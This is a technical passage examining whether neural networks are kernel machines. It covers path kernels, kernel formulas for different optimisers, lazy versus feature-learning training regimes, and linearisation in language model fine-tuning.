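The product of the last two columns is always −(1 − p)∇z, so the residual, 1 − p, has moved from the loss derivative into the gradient feature.

Whether a model's gradient features change in training depends partly on which quantity one counts as its output. This is true even for logistic regression, in which the logit is a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. If the output is the logit, the gradient features are those fixed features, but if it is the log-probability, they shrink by a factor of 50 as that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

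The reduction meets the strict definition on marked inputs, provided the kernel compares input-class pairs. The kernel has to compare pairs because training on an example of one class also lowers the log-probabilities of the others. But every training example now has the same coefficient, so the information learned about the examples in training, which an ordinary kernel machine stores in its coefficients, is all in the kernel. This includes how quickly the network fitted each example.

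The result also applies only to log-probabilities. Explaining a logit would require pairing the query's ∇z with the training example's (1 − p)∇z, and the kernel would no longer be symmetric. Mini-batches also cause a problem for the reduction, because an example's coefficient is zero whenever the batch leaves it out. The exact sum of kernel machines still holds, but its coefficients are no longer constant.

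### Support vector machines and the marker

Chen and colleagues started from a particular kernel machine, the support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. They trained networks with its loss, including a penalty on the last layer's weights. With labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and a constant C that sets the weight of the errors, the output under gradient flow follows

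df(*x*)/dt = −f(*x*) + C Σᵢ yᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*)

where the sum includes only examples that the network misclassifies or that lie inside the margin. A support vector machine trained in the same way follows the same equation with a fixed kernel. The two models therefore agree if the tangent kernel is constant, as it is for infinitely wide networks. For a network of width m and a penalty of strength λ, Chen and colleagues proved that the outputs differ by at most the order of ln m/(λ√m).

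The term −f(*x*) comes from the penalty and makes the initial output decay exponentially, which removes the query-dependent bias without a special starting point. The decay also discounts early learning, since a contribution made t units of time before the end of training is multiplied by e⁻ᵗ.

For networks of finite width, Chen and colleagues' kernel contains the size of the training example's loss derivative, and Bell and colleagues object that this makes it asymmetric. But the marker they use for their own kernel would also fix the asymmetry in this one. We could multiply the gradient feature of each input marked as a training example by minus its loss derivative at that step. The kernel would then be symmetric and positive semidefinite on marked inputs, and every coefficient would equal the step size. This works for any differentiable loss, including squared error, and with mini-batches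 we could set an example's feature to zero when the batch omits it. With the marker, the strict definition excludes very little, because anything that varies between training examples can go into their features.

Bell later dropped the marker in a doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), keeping the exact sum over steps and examples but accepting that the result is "no longer strictly a kernel". This version allows any initial output, does not need a constant loss derivative, and gives the same input the same features whether or not it was a training example. The loss of symmetry matters little for someone who wants to know what each example contributed, because the query and the training example play different roles anyway. This version also implies that if a query's gradient features are orthogonal to all the training examples'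 features throughout the run, training leaves the output on that query unchanged.

### Random batches, momentum and adaptive steps

The exact path kernel describes one particular run. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel instead derive formulas for the average output over all the mini-batches that training might have drawn, from the same initial weights. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent with mini-batches, a constant step size η and a loss averaged over N examples, the formula is

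E[f(*x*; *w*ₖ)] = f(*x*; *w*₀) − (1/N) Σᵢ E[∫ L′ᵢ K(*x*, *x*ᵢ; Z(s)) ds] + O(η)

Here E denotes the average, and Z(s) is an idealised random path that stands in for the weights. Its average direction is the gradient of the full loss, and its random fluctuations have the same covariance as the mini-batch noise. The proof uses a known result that the average of any sufficiently smooth function differs by at most O(η) between the real and idealised paths. The chain rule for random processes then gives the formula, because the noise averages out to first order. The error is proportional to the step size for a fixed total training time, but the theorem does not give the constant of proportionality.

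Other optimisers change the kernel. Momentum adds a decaying share of earlier steps to each new one, so a training example can affect the weights long after its gradient was computed. The formula therefore compares the query's gradient feature at one step with the training example's at an earlier step. The error is again O(η), but the comparison is not symmetric. In the one-weight model, suppose the query's feature is computed at *w* = 0.5 and the training example's at *w* = 0. The similarity is 4 × 1 = 4 for the query *x* = 2 and the example *x* = 1, but 1.5 × 2 = 3 with the roles reversed.

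RMSprop divides the step for each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. Its kernel is a weighted dot product in which weights with large past gradients contribute less. At any moment this kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite, but its weighting depends on every training example through the history of the loss gradient, so removing one example would change the query's similarity to all the others.

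Adam combines momentum with this rescaling, and its kernel includes both. The error bound is weaker, at O(√η). The theorem also assumes that Adam's momentum setting approaches 1 as the step size shrinks, whereas practitioners usually keep it fixed, often at 0.9.

All four theorems require the network and the loss to be smooth functions of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks. A ReLU network is smooth within regions of weight space, but training may repeatedly cross the boundaries between these regions, and the proofs do not cover that case.

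### Second-order corrections

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, worked out the largest part of the O(η) error, leaving a remainder of O(η²). For ordinary gradient descent, the correction has the same form as the main term, but it replaces the tangent kernel with

Kᶜᵘʳ(*x*, *x*ᵢ; *w*) = ∇f(*x*; *w*)ᵀ H ∇f(*x*ᵢ; *w*)

and carries a factor of η/2. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss landscape curves. Two inputs are more similar by this measure if their gradient features agree in directions of high curvature.

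This function is not always a kernel on its own. In the one-weight model at *w* = 0, the second derivative of the loss is −0.5, so the similarity of *x* = 1 with itself is −0.5, and a positive semidefinite kernel cannot have a negative self-similarity. The sum of the tangent kernel and η/2 times this function is a valid kernel if the steps are small enough. That combined kernel depends on the whole training set through H, even at fixed weights.

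Mini-batches add a correction that combines the curvature of the query's output, as a function of the weights, with the covariance of the mini-batch noise. This correction is not a similarity between the query and a training example. It also cannot be assigned to examples one at a time, as the other terms can, because the covariance depends on how far each example's gradient lies from the average gradient. The correction is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size and disappears when each batch is the full training set. Momentum produces similar corrections, but they accumulate along the path with decaying coefficients.

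Guo and colleagues checked the error rates on a network with eight hidden units that learned a one-dimensional curve from 20 points. With full-batch training, the error left after subtracting the main term fell in proportion to η, and the error left after also subtracting the curvature term fell in proportion to η². The second rate also held outside the range of the training data, although the errors there were larger. With mini-batches, the results broadly followed the predicted rates but varied visibly between runs.

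That variation limits what a formula for the average can explain. Guo and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a single run can stray from the average. The bound is proportional to √η and grows with the mini-batch noise, the training time and the sensitivity of the query's output to the weights. At a step size of 0.01, √η is 0.1 while η is 0.01, so the scatter between runs can easily exceed the second-order corrections. In another experiment, they trained a small classifier 20 times at each of several batch sizes, starting from the same weights and changing only the order of the examples. Its outputs varied most with batches of 4 and hardly at all when each batch was the full training set of 800. The variation was greatest for queries near the boundary between the classes.

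### Exactness and the training run

For a single trained network, each more exact version of the kernel has depended more on the particular training run. The discrete formula needs the weights at every step, and the exact path kernel also needs the query's gradients between steps. When the log-softmax is part of the model, the kernel also includes the network's errors on its training examples, which change during training.

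The formulas for average outputs depend less on the realised run because they average over the random draw of batches. Estimating them directly takes many runs, and they do not explain why one network's output differs from the average. They also include more of the training procedure in the kernel, such as the optimiser's memory and the curvature of the loss. Morel describes the network's prediction under these formulas as a "trajectory-dependent interpolation of the training data". Unless the tangent kernel stays constant, none of these versions provides a kernel that one could compute before training.

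## What "predefined" can mean, and which senses hold

"Features" in Domingos's claim could mean the rule that computes a gradient, the feature vectors before training, the feature vectors after training, or the whole series of feature vectors an input has during training. The first two exist before training, while the other two depend on the labels.

The one-weight model, with output *wx* + *w*²*x*²/2, shows the difference. Suppose we train it twice from *w* = 0 on the single input *x* = 1, first with target 1.5 and then with target 4. The first run ends at *w* = 1 and the second at *w* = 2. For the query *x* = 2, the four candidates are:

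| Meaning of "features" | What one must know | Target 1.5 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient rule | Architecture | 2 + 4*w* | 2 + 4*w* |
| Initial features | Architecture, initial weights | 2 | 2 |
| Final features | Architecture, final weights | 6 | 10 |
| Gradient history | Architecture, weights throughout training | 2 rising to 6 | 2 rising to 10 |

The gradient rule depends only on the architecture and on which quantity we choose as the output, so it is the same whatever the labels are. But until the weights *w* have values, the rule doesn't give a feature vector, and we can't use it to measure how similar two inputs are. Courtois and colleagues therefore define the feature vector only at a stated setting of the weights.

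The initial features are predefined in the full sense, like *x* and *x*² in the stopping-distance model. Computing them requires the initial weights, which are usually random, but no training data. However, the trained network does not necessarily predict with them. According to Chen and colleagues, it does so only if its output is close to the initial output plus the dot product of the initial gradient feature and the change in the weights. The one-weight model does not meet this condition, since regression on its initial feature predicts 3 at *x* = 2, while the trained model predicts 4.

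Part of a network can keep its initial features while the rest changes. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel trained a network with six ReLU units on inputs from 0 to 1.98. Each unit outputs zero below a threshold. When one unit's threshold started at 2, no training input activated it, so its weights never changed and its entries in the gradient feature stayed as they were at the start. Those entries were nonzero for test inputs above 2, where the network used weights that training had never adjusted. Its test loss stayed higher than that of a network whose thresholds all started within the training range.

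Once training stops, the final features are a fixed function of the input, and every other quantity inside the network is fixed in the same sense. Anyone with the final weights can compute the features without seeing the training data. But the labels helped set those weights, which is why the table shows 6 for one target and 10 for the other.

The gradient history is the path kernel's feature vector. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that the learning algorithm, the training set and the training time determine the path, so the labels affect every part of the history after the starting point. Training speed also affects the path kernel. If the one-weight model trains at half speed, it passes through the same weights in twice the time, so the path kernel doubles and the coefficient halves. The training example's contribution to the output stays the same.

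In Domingos's phrase "the gradients of a predefined function", then, "predefined" applies to the function and not to the values of its gradients.

### Selecting from a fixed space

Domingos's stronger argument is that gradient descent only selects features from a space that already exists. More precisely, every setting of the weights has its own tangent kernel, and the architecture determines this collection of kernels before training begins. The path kernel adds up the kernels along the training path, counting each in proportion to the time training spends near its weights. In the one-weight model, the architecture provides a feature *x* + *wx*² for every number *w*, and the run with target 1.5 uses those from *w* = 0 to *w* = 1.

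This describes training correctly, but it applies equally to hidden layers. The hidden unit of the three-weight network computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The architecture fixes that formula, and training selects b₁ and b₂. When researchers say that a network has learned a feature, they usually mean that training made such a selection. The same reasoning covers the network's output, because the architecture fixes the collection of functions f(·; *w*) and training selects one. If selection from a fixed collection makes something predefined, the trained network's predictions are predefined too.

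We also can't call gradient features predefined and hidden activations learned, because the gradient feature contains the activations, as in the three-weight network. Chen and colleagues describe how the last hidden layer's activations can be either fixed or learned. Training only the output weights with their loss gives a support vector machine whose features are the fixed activations, while training the whole network changes the activations.

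*The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) defines feature learning in a way that separates fixed functions from the features learned from them. A linear model multiplies each weight by a fixed function of the input. A nonlinear model also has terms in which products of weights multiply other fixed functions. The function that multiplies a small change in a weight is then an "effective" feature, which depends on the current weights. In the one-weight model, for example, the fixed functions are *x* and *x*², and the effective feature is *x* + *wx*², so training sets the proportions of *x* and *x*². Under this definition, any model with effective features can learn features.

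Incudini and colleagues adopted Domingos's path kernel to capture feature learning, the opposite of his reading. They work on quantum neural networks, which run on a quantum computer and have little capacity to learn features in successive layers. They tested the kernel on a mixture of clusters in which clusters at opposite corners share a class, so no straight line separates the classes. The path kernel classified these points better than a quantum version of the neural tangent kernel. Computing the path kernel requires a training run that has already used the labels, which gives it an advantage no predefined kernel can have.

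In the introduction to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel write that the kernel of a finite network becomes "intrinsically data-dependent", and later that gradient descent selects features from "a space fixed by the network architecture". These statements are consistent if the space is the collection of all kernels the architecture allows and the data determine which of them training uses. They again call the kernel data-dependent in their second-order paper. The sentence about selection also presents it as a challenge to the view that deep learning discovers new representations. That contrast does not hold, because discovering a representation by training also means selecting one that the architecture can express.

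### Learned kernels and the limits of an architecture

The best defence of Domingos starts from his own definition, which allows a kernel to be learned. People often tune a kernel on data, for example by adjusting the width of a Gaussian, and still call the result a kernel machine. We can reasonably describe a neural network the same way, but then we have to give up the claim that networks do not learn representations, because a kernel is a dot product of features and can't change unless the features do.

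The architecture does restrict which kernels can arise. In the three-weight network, the tangent kernel at any weights is

K(*x*, *x*′; *w*) = (b·*x*)(b·*x*′) + a²(*x*·*x*′)

where b is the pair (b₁, b₂). Training can change a and b, but no training set can introduce a feature such as x₁x₂. The network's output is always linear in its input, so it could never separate the clusters in Incudini and colleagues' problem. In larger networks the restriction can be useful, as in the convolutional networks that Domingos gave as an example.

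The restriction explains less when the family is larger. According to universal approximation theorems, sufficiently wide networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so knowing that training selected their features from a fixed family rules out very little.

### The dot product comes from calculus

Domingos also took it as evidence that deep networks use their features through dot products, as other kernel machines do. But the dot product appears before gradient descent enters the argument. If the weights move along any smooth path *w*(t) from time 0 to time T, then

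f(*x*; *w*(T)) − f(*x*; *w*(0)) = ∫ ∇f(*x*; *w*(t)) · (d*w*/dt) dt

This follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. The formula contains no loss or training data, so it holds even if someone changes the weights by hand, or draws a straight line from random weights to the weights of a network that an evolutionary search found. In the one-weight model, if we raised *w* from 0 to 3 and then lowered it to 1, the output would still change by *x* + *x*²/2, because the changes between 1 and 3 cancel.

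Every differentiable model has the dot-product form, whatever method produced its weights, so the form is not evidence that deep networks rely on predefined features. Gradient descent supplies only the velocity of the weights, which is a sum with one term per training example. Only this sum makes it possible to credit anything to the examples.

For the same reason, Bell and colleagues can extend their exact formula to any first-order method whose updates combine model gradients over subsets of the training data, including methods with adaptive step sizes and integration schemes such as leapfrog. The formula is also exact for adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, but it has to be approximated in practice because the sum ranges over a continuum of possible altered images.

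### One function, several decompositions

The left-hand side of the calculus identity depends only on the path's endpoints, but its division among training examples also depends on what happened in between. Two runs can therefore end at the same weights, and so compute the same function, with different contributions from the training examples.

Suppose the one-weight model has two training examples, A with *x* = 1 and target 1.5, and B with *x* = 2 and target 4. Both fit exactly at *w* = 1, where the output for the query *x* = 3 is 7.5. We start from *w* = 0 each time, follow gradient flow, and vary only the order of the examples:

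| Training order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Output at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.860 | 6.640 | 7.5 |
| A until *w* = 0.5, then B | 2.625 | 4.875 | 7.5 |
| B until *w* = 0.5, then A | 4.875 | 2.625 | 7.5 |
| A only | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

In the last row, the model has zero error on B although it never trained on B, so adding B at the end would change nothing.

Linear models can have the same ambiguity only if the training examples' feature vectors are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels out. In the stopping-distance model, the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 4) point in different directions, so only one pair of coefficients adds up to the final weights (2, 3). The two examples therefore contribute 12 and 21 metres to the prediction at speed 3 in every gradient descent run from zero to those weights.

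Once training changes the gradient features, their linear independence no longer guarantees a unique way to divide an output among the training examples. In the three-weight network with target 1 for both P and Q, the gradient features of the two inputs are linearly independent throughout training, yet two training orders that end at the same weights divide the output on P differently. If we train on P until b₁ reaches about 0.71 and then on Q, the second phase raises a, which raises the output on P from 0.87 to 1, so Q contributes 0.13. If we train on Q first until b₂ reaches about 0.71 and then on P, Q contributes nothing to the output on P, because b₁ is still zero while we train on Q.

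The contributions thus describe a training run and cannot be determined from the finished function alone. Two people with identical networks could explain the same prediction differently, and each explanation would be correct for the run that produced that person's copy.

### Any function can be a kernel machine

The name "kernel machine" adds little if the kernel may depend on the trained model. Take any function f and define

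K(*x*, *x*′) = f(*x*)f(*x*′)

This is a valid kernel, since it is the dot product of feature vectors with the single entry f(*x*). If f is nonzero on some training example *x*₁, we can give that example the coefficient 1/f(*x*₁) and all others zero. The resulting kernel machine computes f(*x*)f(*x*₁)/f(*x*₁) = f(*x*). Its coefficients do not depend on the query and its bias is zero, so it meets Bell and colleagues' strict definition. (If f is zero on every training example, we can use f + 1 in the kernel and set the bias to −1.) The construction works for a neural network, a lookup table or a formula written without any data.

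It also produces uninformative explanations. For the stopping-distance function 2*x* + 3*x*², we can use this kernel to credit all 33 metres at speed 3 to the example at speed 1. We can also give each example a coefficient proportional to its own output, which credits about 2.9 metres to speed 1 and 30.1 to speed 2. Both are correct kernel-machine decompositions, but neither reflects how training produced the function.

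The path kernel is much less arbitrary, because it comes from the actual gradients of a particular run. But that means the information lies in how the kernel arose. Merely knowing that some kernel machine reproduces the network is not enough to apply results about ordinary kernel machines. A blog post, *Every Model is Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025), makes this step. It argues that networks behave as kernel machines whether their features stay fixed or change a great deal, and that this justifies using kernel methods to analyse deep learning. (Kernel ridge regression is a kernel machine trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights.)

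Many such results require a kernel chosen without looking at the labels. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues start from a classic bound on how much a kernel machine can adapt to random labels, and so on how much worse it can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose f takes only the values 1 and −1 and has memorised 10,000 coin-flip labels. With the kernel f(*x*)f(*x*′), f has a complexity of 1 by the bound's measure, and the bound's main term is about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. That would suggest f does almost as well on new data as on its training data, but it gets all the training labels right and only about half of the new ones. The bound doesn't apply here because its proof assumes a kernel that doesn't depend on the training labels.

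If the kernel is fixed before training, a model trained on n examples must be a weighted sum of n functions that don't depend on the labels, plus perhaps a constant. In the stopping-distance model, every possible prediction rule is a multiple of *x* plus a multiple of *x*², whatever distances we measure. The same kind of restriction applies to a neural network only to the extent that its gradient features stay close to their initial values.

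## When gradient features stay fixed

Under some conditions, called the lazy regime, training changes a network's output but hardly changes its gradients. The network then predicts with features that existed before training, as Domingos claimed all networks do.

### How far the weights have to move

If training moves the weights by Δ*w*, the gradient feature of an input changes by approximately ∇²f · Δ*w*, where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The feature stays nearly fixed if this product is small compared with the feature itself.

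The gradient also determines how far the weights have to move. To change the output by an amount δ, they must travel a distance of at least about δ/‖∇f‖, where the double bars denote size. Combining the two gives a rough estimate:

relative change in the feature ≈ δ × ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

For the one-weight model at *w* = 0 and *x* = 1, both derivatives are 1 and the output has to rise by 1.5, so the estimate is 1.5. The feature actually doubles, from 1 to 2, and both the estimated and actual changes are far too large for training to be lazy.

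Multiplying the model's output by a constant α multiplies both derivatives by α. The estimate has the square of the first derivative in its denominator, so it shrinks by a factor of α. With α = 100, the model is 100(*wx* + *w*²*x*²/2). Training on the same example, *x* = 1 with target 1.5, now stops at *w* ≈ 0.0149 instead of 1. The prediction at *x* = 2 falls from 4 to about 3.02, close to the 3 predicted by regression on the initial feature.

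| Output multiplied by | Final weight | Growth of the feature of *x* = 2 | Prediction at *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 28% | 3.196 |
| 100 | 0.0149 | 3.0% | 3.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.3% | 3.002 |

Sutherland's lecture notes *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023) credit this approach to Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) and compare it to zooming in on the model's linear approximation. The approach works at any width, but the constant also multiplies the output before training, so that output should start at zero, as it does here. Sutherland mentions symmetric choices of starting weights that guarantee this for a network.

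### Very wide networks

Jacot and colleagues reached the same regime by increasing the network's width, which can act like a scale factor on the output. For example, we can add up the outputs of N copies of the one-weight model and divide by √N. All copies start at zero and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical, and the total is √N(*wx* + *w*²*x*²/2). Ten thousand copies therefore behave exactly like one copy with its output multiplied by 100, and they predict 3.02.

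The units of a real network start with different random weights, but the scaling has a similar effect. Sutherland analyses the network

f(*x*) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · *x*)

in which σ is a smooth nonlinear function, each aⱼ is fixed at 1 or −1, and training adjusts the weights wⱼ of the N hidden units. The gradient has about the same total size at any width. A total weight movement of about 1 is therefore enough to change the output by about 1, and each unit's share of that movement is only about 1/√N. The second derivatives also shrink as 1/√N.

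The linearised model is the initial output plus the dot product of the initial gradient feature and the weight change. Sutherland proves that it differs from this network's actual output by at most

β‖*x*‖²‖Δ*w*‖² / (2√N)

where β is the largest second derivative of σ. With β = 1, an input of length 1 and a total weight movement of 1, the bound for 10,000 units is 0.005. For ReLU, which has a kink, the notes give a bound that shrinks only with the sixth root of the width, so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many units.

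As the width goes to infinity, even the random starting weights average out. For the ReLU version of this network, with normally distributed starting weights, the tangent kernel becomes

K(*x*, *x*′) = (*x* · *x*′)(π − θ)/(2π)

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees have a similarity of 1/6, and each has a similarity of 1/2 with itself. Anyone can compute these values without training data or a network.

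### The prediction in closed form

If the kernel is fixed and the loss is squared error, gradient flow has an exact solution. Let *K* be the matrix of kernel values between training examples, k(*x*) the list of kernel values between the query and each example, y the targets, f₀(*x*) the initial output on the query, and f₀(X) the initial outputs on the training examples. After training for a time t, the output is

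fₜ(*x*) = f₀(*x*) + k(*x*)ᵀ *K*⁻¹ (I − e^(−t*K*)) (y − f₀(X))

If *K* is invertible, the exponential tends to zero and the output settles at

f(*x*) = f₀(*x*) + k(*x*)ᵀ *K*⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is kernel regression. The coefficients *K*⁻¹(y − f₀(X)) are the same for every query, which removes the main difficulty with Domingos's coefficients. For the one-weight model with its initial feature, *K* is 1 and k(2) is 2, so the formula gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. For the stopping-distance model, *K* has the rows (2, 6) and (6, 20), and the formula gives the coefficients 1 and 0.5, the same ones that gradient descent found.

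The exponential also shows that training fits each eigenvector of *K*, which represents a pattern in the targets, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. The stopping-distance model has eigenvalues of about 21.8 and 0.18, so one combination of the two distances converges about 120 times faster than the other. This is why gradient descent needed several hundred steps for such a small problem.

### Infinite width with changing features

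Width alone does not fix the features. If we divide the sum of the N copies of the one-weight model by N instead of √N, the total is *wx* + *w*²*x*²/2, and the prediction is 4 at every width. In the estimate from the start of this section, the squared gradient and the second derivative now both shrink as 1/N, so their ratio stays the same. Each unit contributes so little to the output that it has to change noticeably for the output to change at all. (Training also needs steps N times as large to take the same time.)

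Greg Yang and Edward Hu studied such scalings for general networks and found infinite-width limits in which hidden layers keep learning features. They achieve this with a scaling they call μP. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025), μP for networks with one hidden layer is equivalent to the mean-field regime, which corresponds to dividing by N.

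St-Arnaud and colleagues nevertheless consider the contrast between lazy training and feature learning too simple. In their experiments with very wide networks under Jacot and colleagues' scaling, the change in each hidden unit vanished as width grew, but the combined change did not. They also proved that the activations of the last hidden layer do not stay constant. Both findings are compatible with a fixed kernel. In a layer of N units, changes of size 1/√N have a combined size of 1, which is enough to change the output. But the activation vector has a length of about √N, so the change is relatively tiny and barely affects the kernel.

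### The Alignment Forum debate

A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, used the infinite-width result to argue that fixed-kernel models miss something important about neural networks. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* draws largely on Yang's work. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, and GP for Gaussian process, which here describes infinitely wide random networks that fit the data.)

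The post's author uses "feature learning" to mean that neurons come to represent things such as curves, elements of grammar or cats. In the fixed-kernel limit, the function each neuron computes does not change. A car detector would therefore have to exist before training, which is extremely unlikely in a random network. The author also argued that such models cannot do transfer learning, in which training on one task helps with another, because the second task would start with the same features as the first.

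One commenter asked how the output could change if no neuron did. The author replied that the output adds up so many neurons that a vanishingly small change in each is enough. The commenter accepted the proof but questioned what it meant for features, since a feature might be a linear combination of neurons. The author conceded that some combinations change in the limit, such as the one that weights each neuron by its effect on the output, but suspected that few others do.

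The commenter also pointed out that a constant kernel does not rule out transfer. Pretraining changes the function the second task starts from. This can speed up training and affects which solution training finds when several fit the data. The author agreed that "can't do transfer learning" had been careless and changed the claim to "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". For example, a model that had learned about eyes could transfer that knowledge only if eyes related to the output in the same way in both tasks.

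The stopping-distance model shows what this minimal transfer looks like. Suppose pretraining has taught it the function 2*x* + 3*x*², and the new task provides only one example, at speed 1:

| New task | Correct value at speed 3 | Prediction, starting from zero | Prediction, starting from the pretrained function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| Same function with its sign reversed | −33 | −30 | −27 |

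Pretraining helps with the first task but hurts with the second, even though both tasks depend on speed in the same way except for the sign. A network that had learned a hidden unit computing 2*x* + 3*x*² could solve the second task by flipping the sign of one output weight.

Another objection drew on pruning research, which had found that large random networks contain subnetworks that perform well without training, so a random network might already contain car detectors. The author replied that these detectors would be too rare to affect the kernel significantly, and that choosing which connections to prune is itself a way of optimising the network.

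The first commenter wanted experiments and had found a study by Maddox and colleagues of transfer with tangent kernels. The author pointed out that Maddox and colleagues had trained a network in the ordinary way before computing its kernel, so the features came from training. The author also cited a comparison between ordinary training and regression with the kernels of finite networks. Kernel regression was less accurate by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 18 on a subset of ImageNet (a larger photograph collection). The commenter then moved "moderately" towards the author's view.

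Sutherland also cites theoretical support for the post's main point. Yehudai and Shamir proved that a kernel method needs a function of exponentially large norm to learn even a single ReLU unit. This implies, roughly, that the number of training examples the kernel method needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whereas gradient descent on a network needs only polynomially many. The limit still approximates some networks reasonably well, and Sutherland considers it the only setting with proofs that gradient descent works for deep nonlinear networks.

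### Attention and practical widths

Whether real networks are wide enough depends on their architecture. Current language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different parts of the input according to how well those parts match. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) studies a simplified form of attention that replaces each training input with a sum of all the training inputs, each weighted by its dot product with the input being replaced. A ReLU network with one hidden layer then classifies the result.

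The width in their theorem depends on the condition number of the matrix of dot products between inputs, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest nonzero one. Attention cubes the condition number, and the width grows with the condition number's sixth power times n log n, where n is the number of training examples. For MNIST, the condition number is about 1,200 and its sixth power is about 3 × 10¹⁸, so with 60,000 images the width is more than 10²⁴. For CIFAR-10, it is more than 10²⁹. By comparison, the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

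The title overstates the result. The proof only bounds from above how far the kernel deviates from its limit, so it shows that such enormous widths are sufficient but not that they are necessary. The attention step also has no trainable weights and mixes examples across the whole training set, whereas a language model's attention mixes words within one text. Minoza and colleagues extend the theorem to trainable projections, though they rely partly on experiments for the usual random starting weights.

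They also measured how far trained networks were from the infinite-width prediction, at widths of up to 4,096:

| Data | Network | Distance at width 16 | Distance at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain ReLU | 45.1 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | With attention | 10.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain ReLU | 246.2 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With attention | 3.7 | 12.6 |

The attention networks moved further from the prediction as they got wider, which supports the title's claim. But on CIFAR-10, the attention network was closer to its prediction than the plain network was, even at the largest width.

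*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence that pretraining a language model from scratch is not lazy. It reports that after 5,000 steps, both the weights and the hidden states had moved far from their starting values.

### Fine-tuning with few examples

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a narrower task. It is more likely to be lazy, because a model that already does well on a task needs only a small change δ in its output.

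Malladi, Wettig and colleagues made this argument precise in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They considered tasks phrased as filling in a blank, which the model was trained to do in pretraining. For example, the model might choose "great" or "terrible" to complete a sentence after a film review. They assumed that wider pretrained models do better on such a task, and that an infinitely wide one solves it before fine-tuning starts. Under these assumptions, they proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows.

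They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks. With 64 examples per class, it reached 89.2% on film reviews, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, it reached 77.8%, compared with 93.2% for fine-tuning.

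A kernel can do well on a task even if fine-tuning does not follow it, so Malladi and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning did. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed, but the thresholds, which they chose by hand, were loose. The linearised model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the entries of the tangent kernel could change by an average of up to twice their original size. In the unscaled one-weight model, the kernel between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 has tripled halfway through training, which is a change of exactly twice its original size.

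### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains a correction to it, the product of two much smaller matrices. Malladi and colleagues proved that, for plain stochastic gradient descent, LoRA approximately preserves the tangent kernel of full fine-tuning if the dimension shared by the two smaller matrices is large enough. The result explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning is already lazy.

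Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, encouraged laziness by adding a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights. For squared error and gradient descent, they derived a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned and linearised models. They then tested LoRA on RoBERTa-base with the usual classification loss and optimiser. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. These are some of the results for film reviews:

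| Penalty strength | Weight movement | KL divergence from the linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 0.578 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.545 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

For scale, the KL divergence is 0.54 when one model is certain of an answer and the other gives it a probability of 0.58. A strong penalty reduced the gap, but a weak one slightly increased it, even though the weights moved less. The gap was smaller on a grammar task, at 0.21 without a penalty, but it also did not fall steadily as the penalty grew. Linearisation therefore describes these LoRA runs only roughly.

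### Larger models and reinforcement learning

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports small errors for the linear approximation in three models with 7 to 13 billion weights, averaging from about 0.0008 to 0.018 on two tasks. But a model that is close to linear for one task can be less so for combinations of tasks. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) found that the gradient correctly predicted the change in loss on a single task when the changes to a trained transformer's weights were small enough. Interactions between two tasks often became unpredictable at much smaller weight changes.

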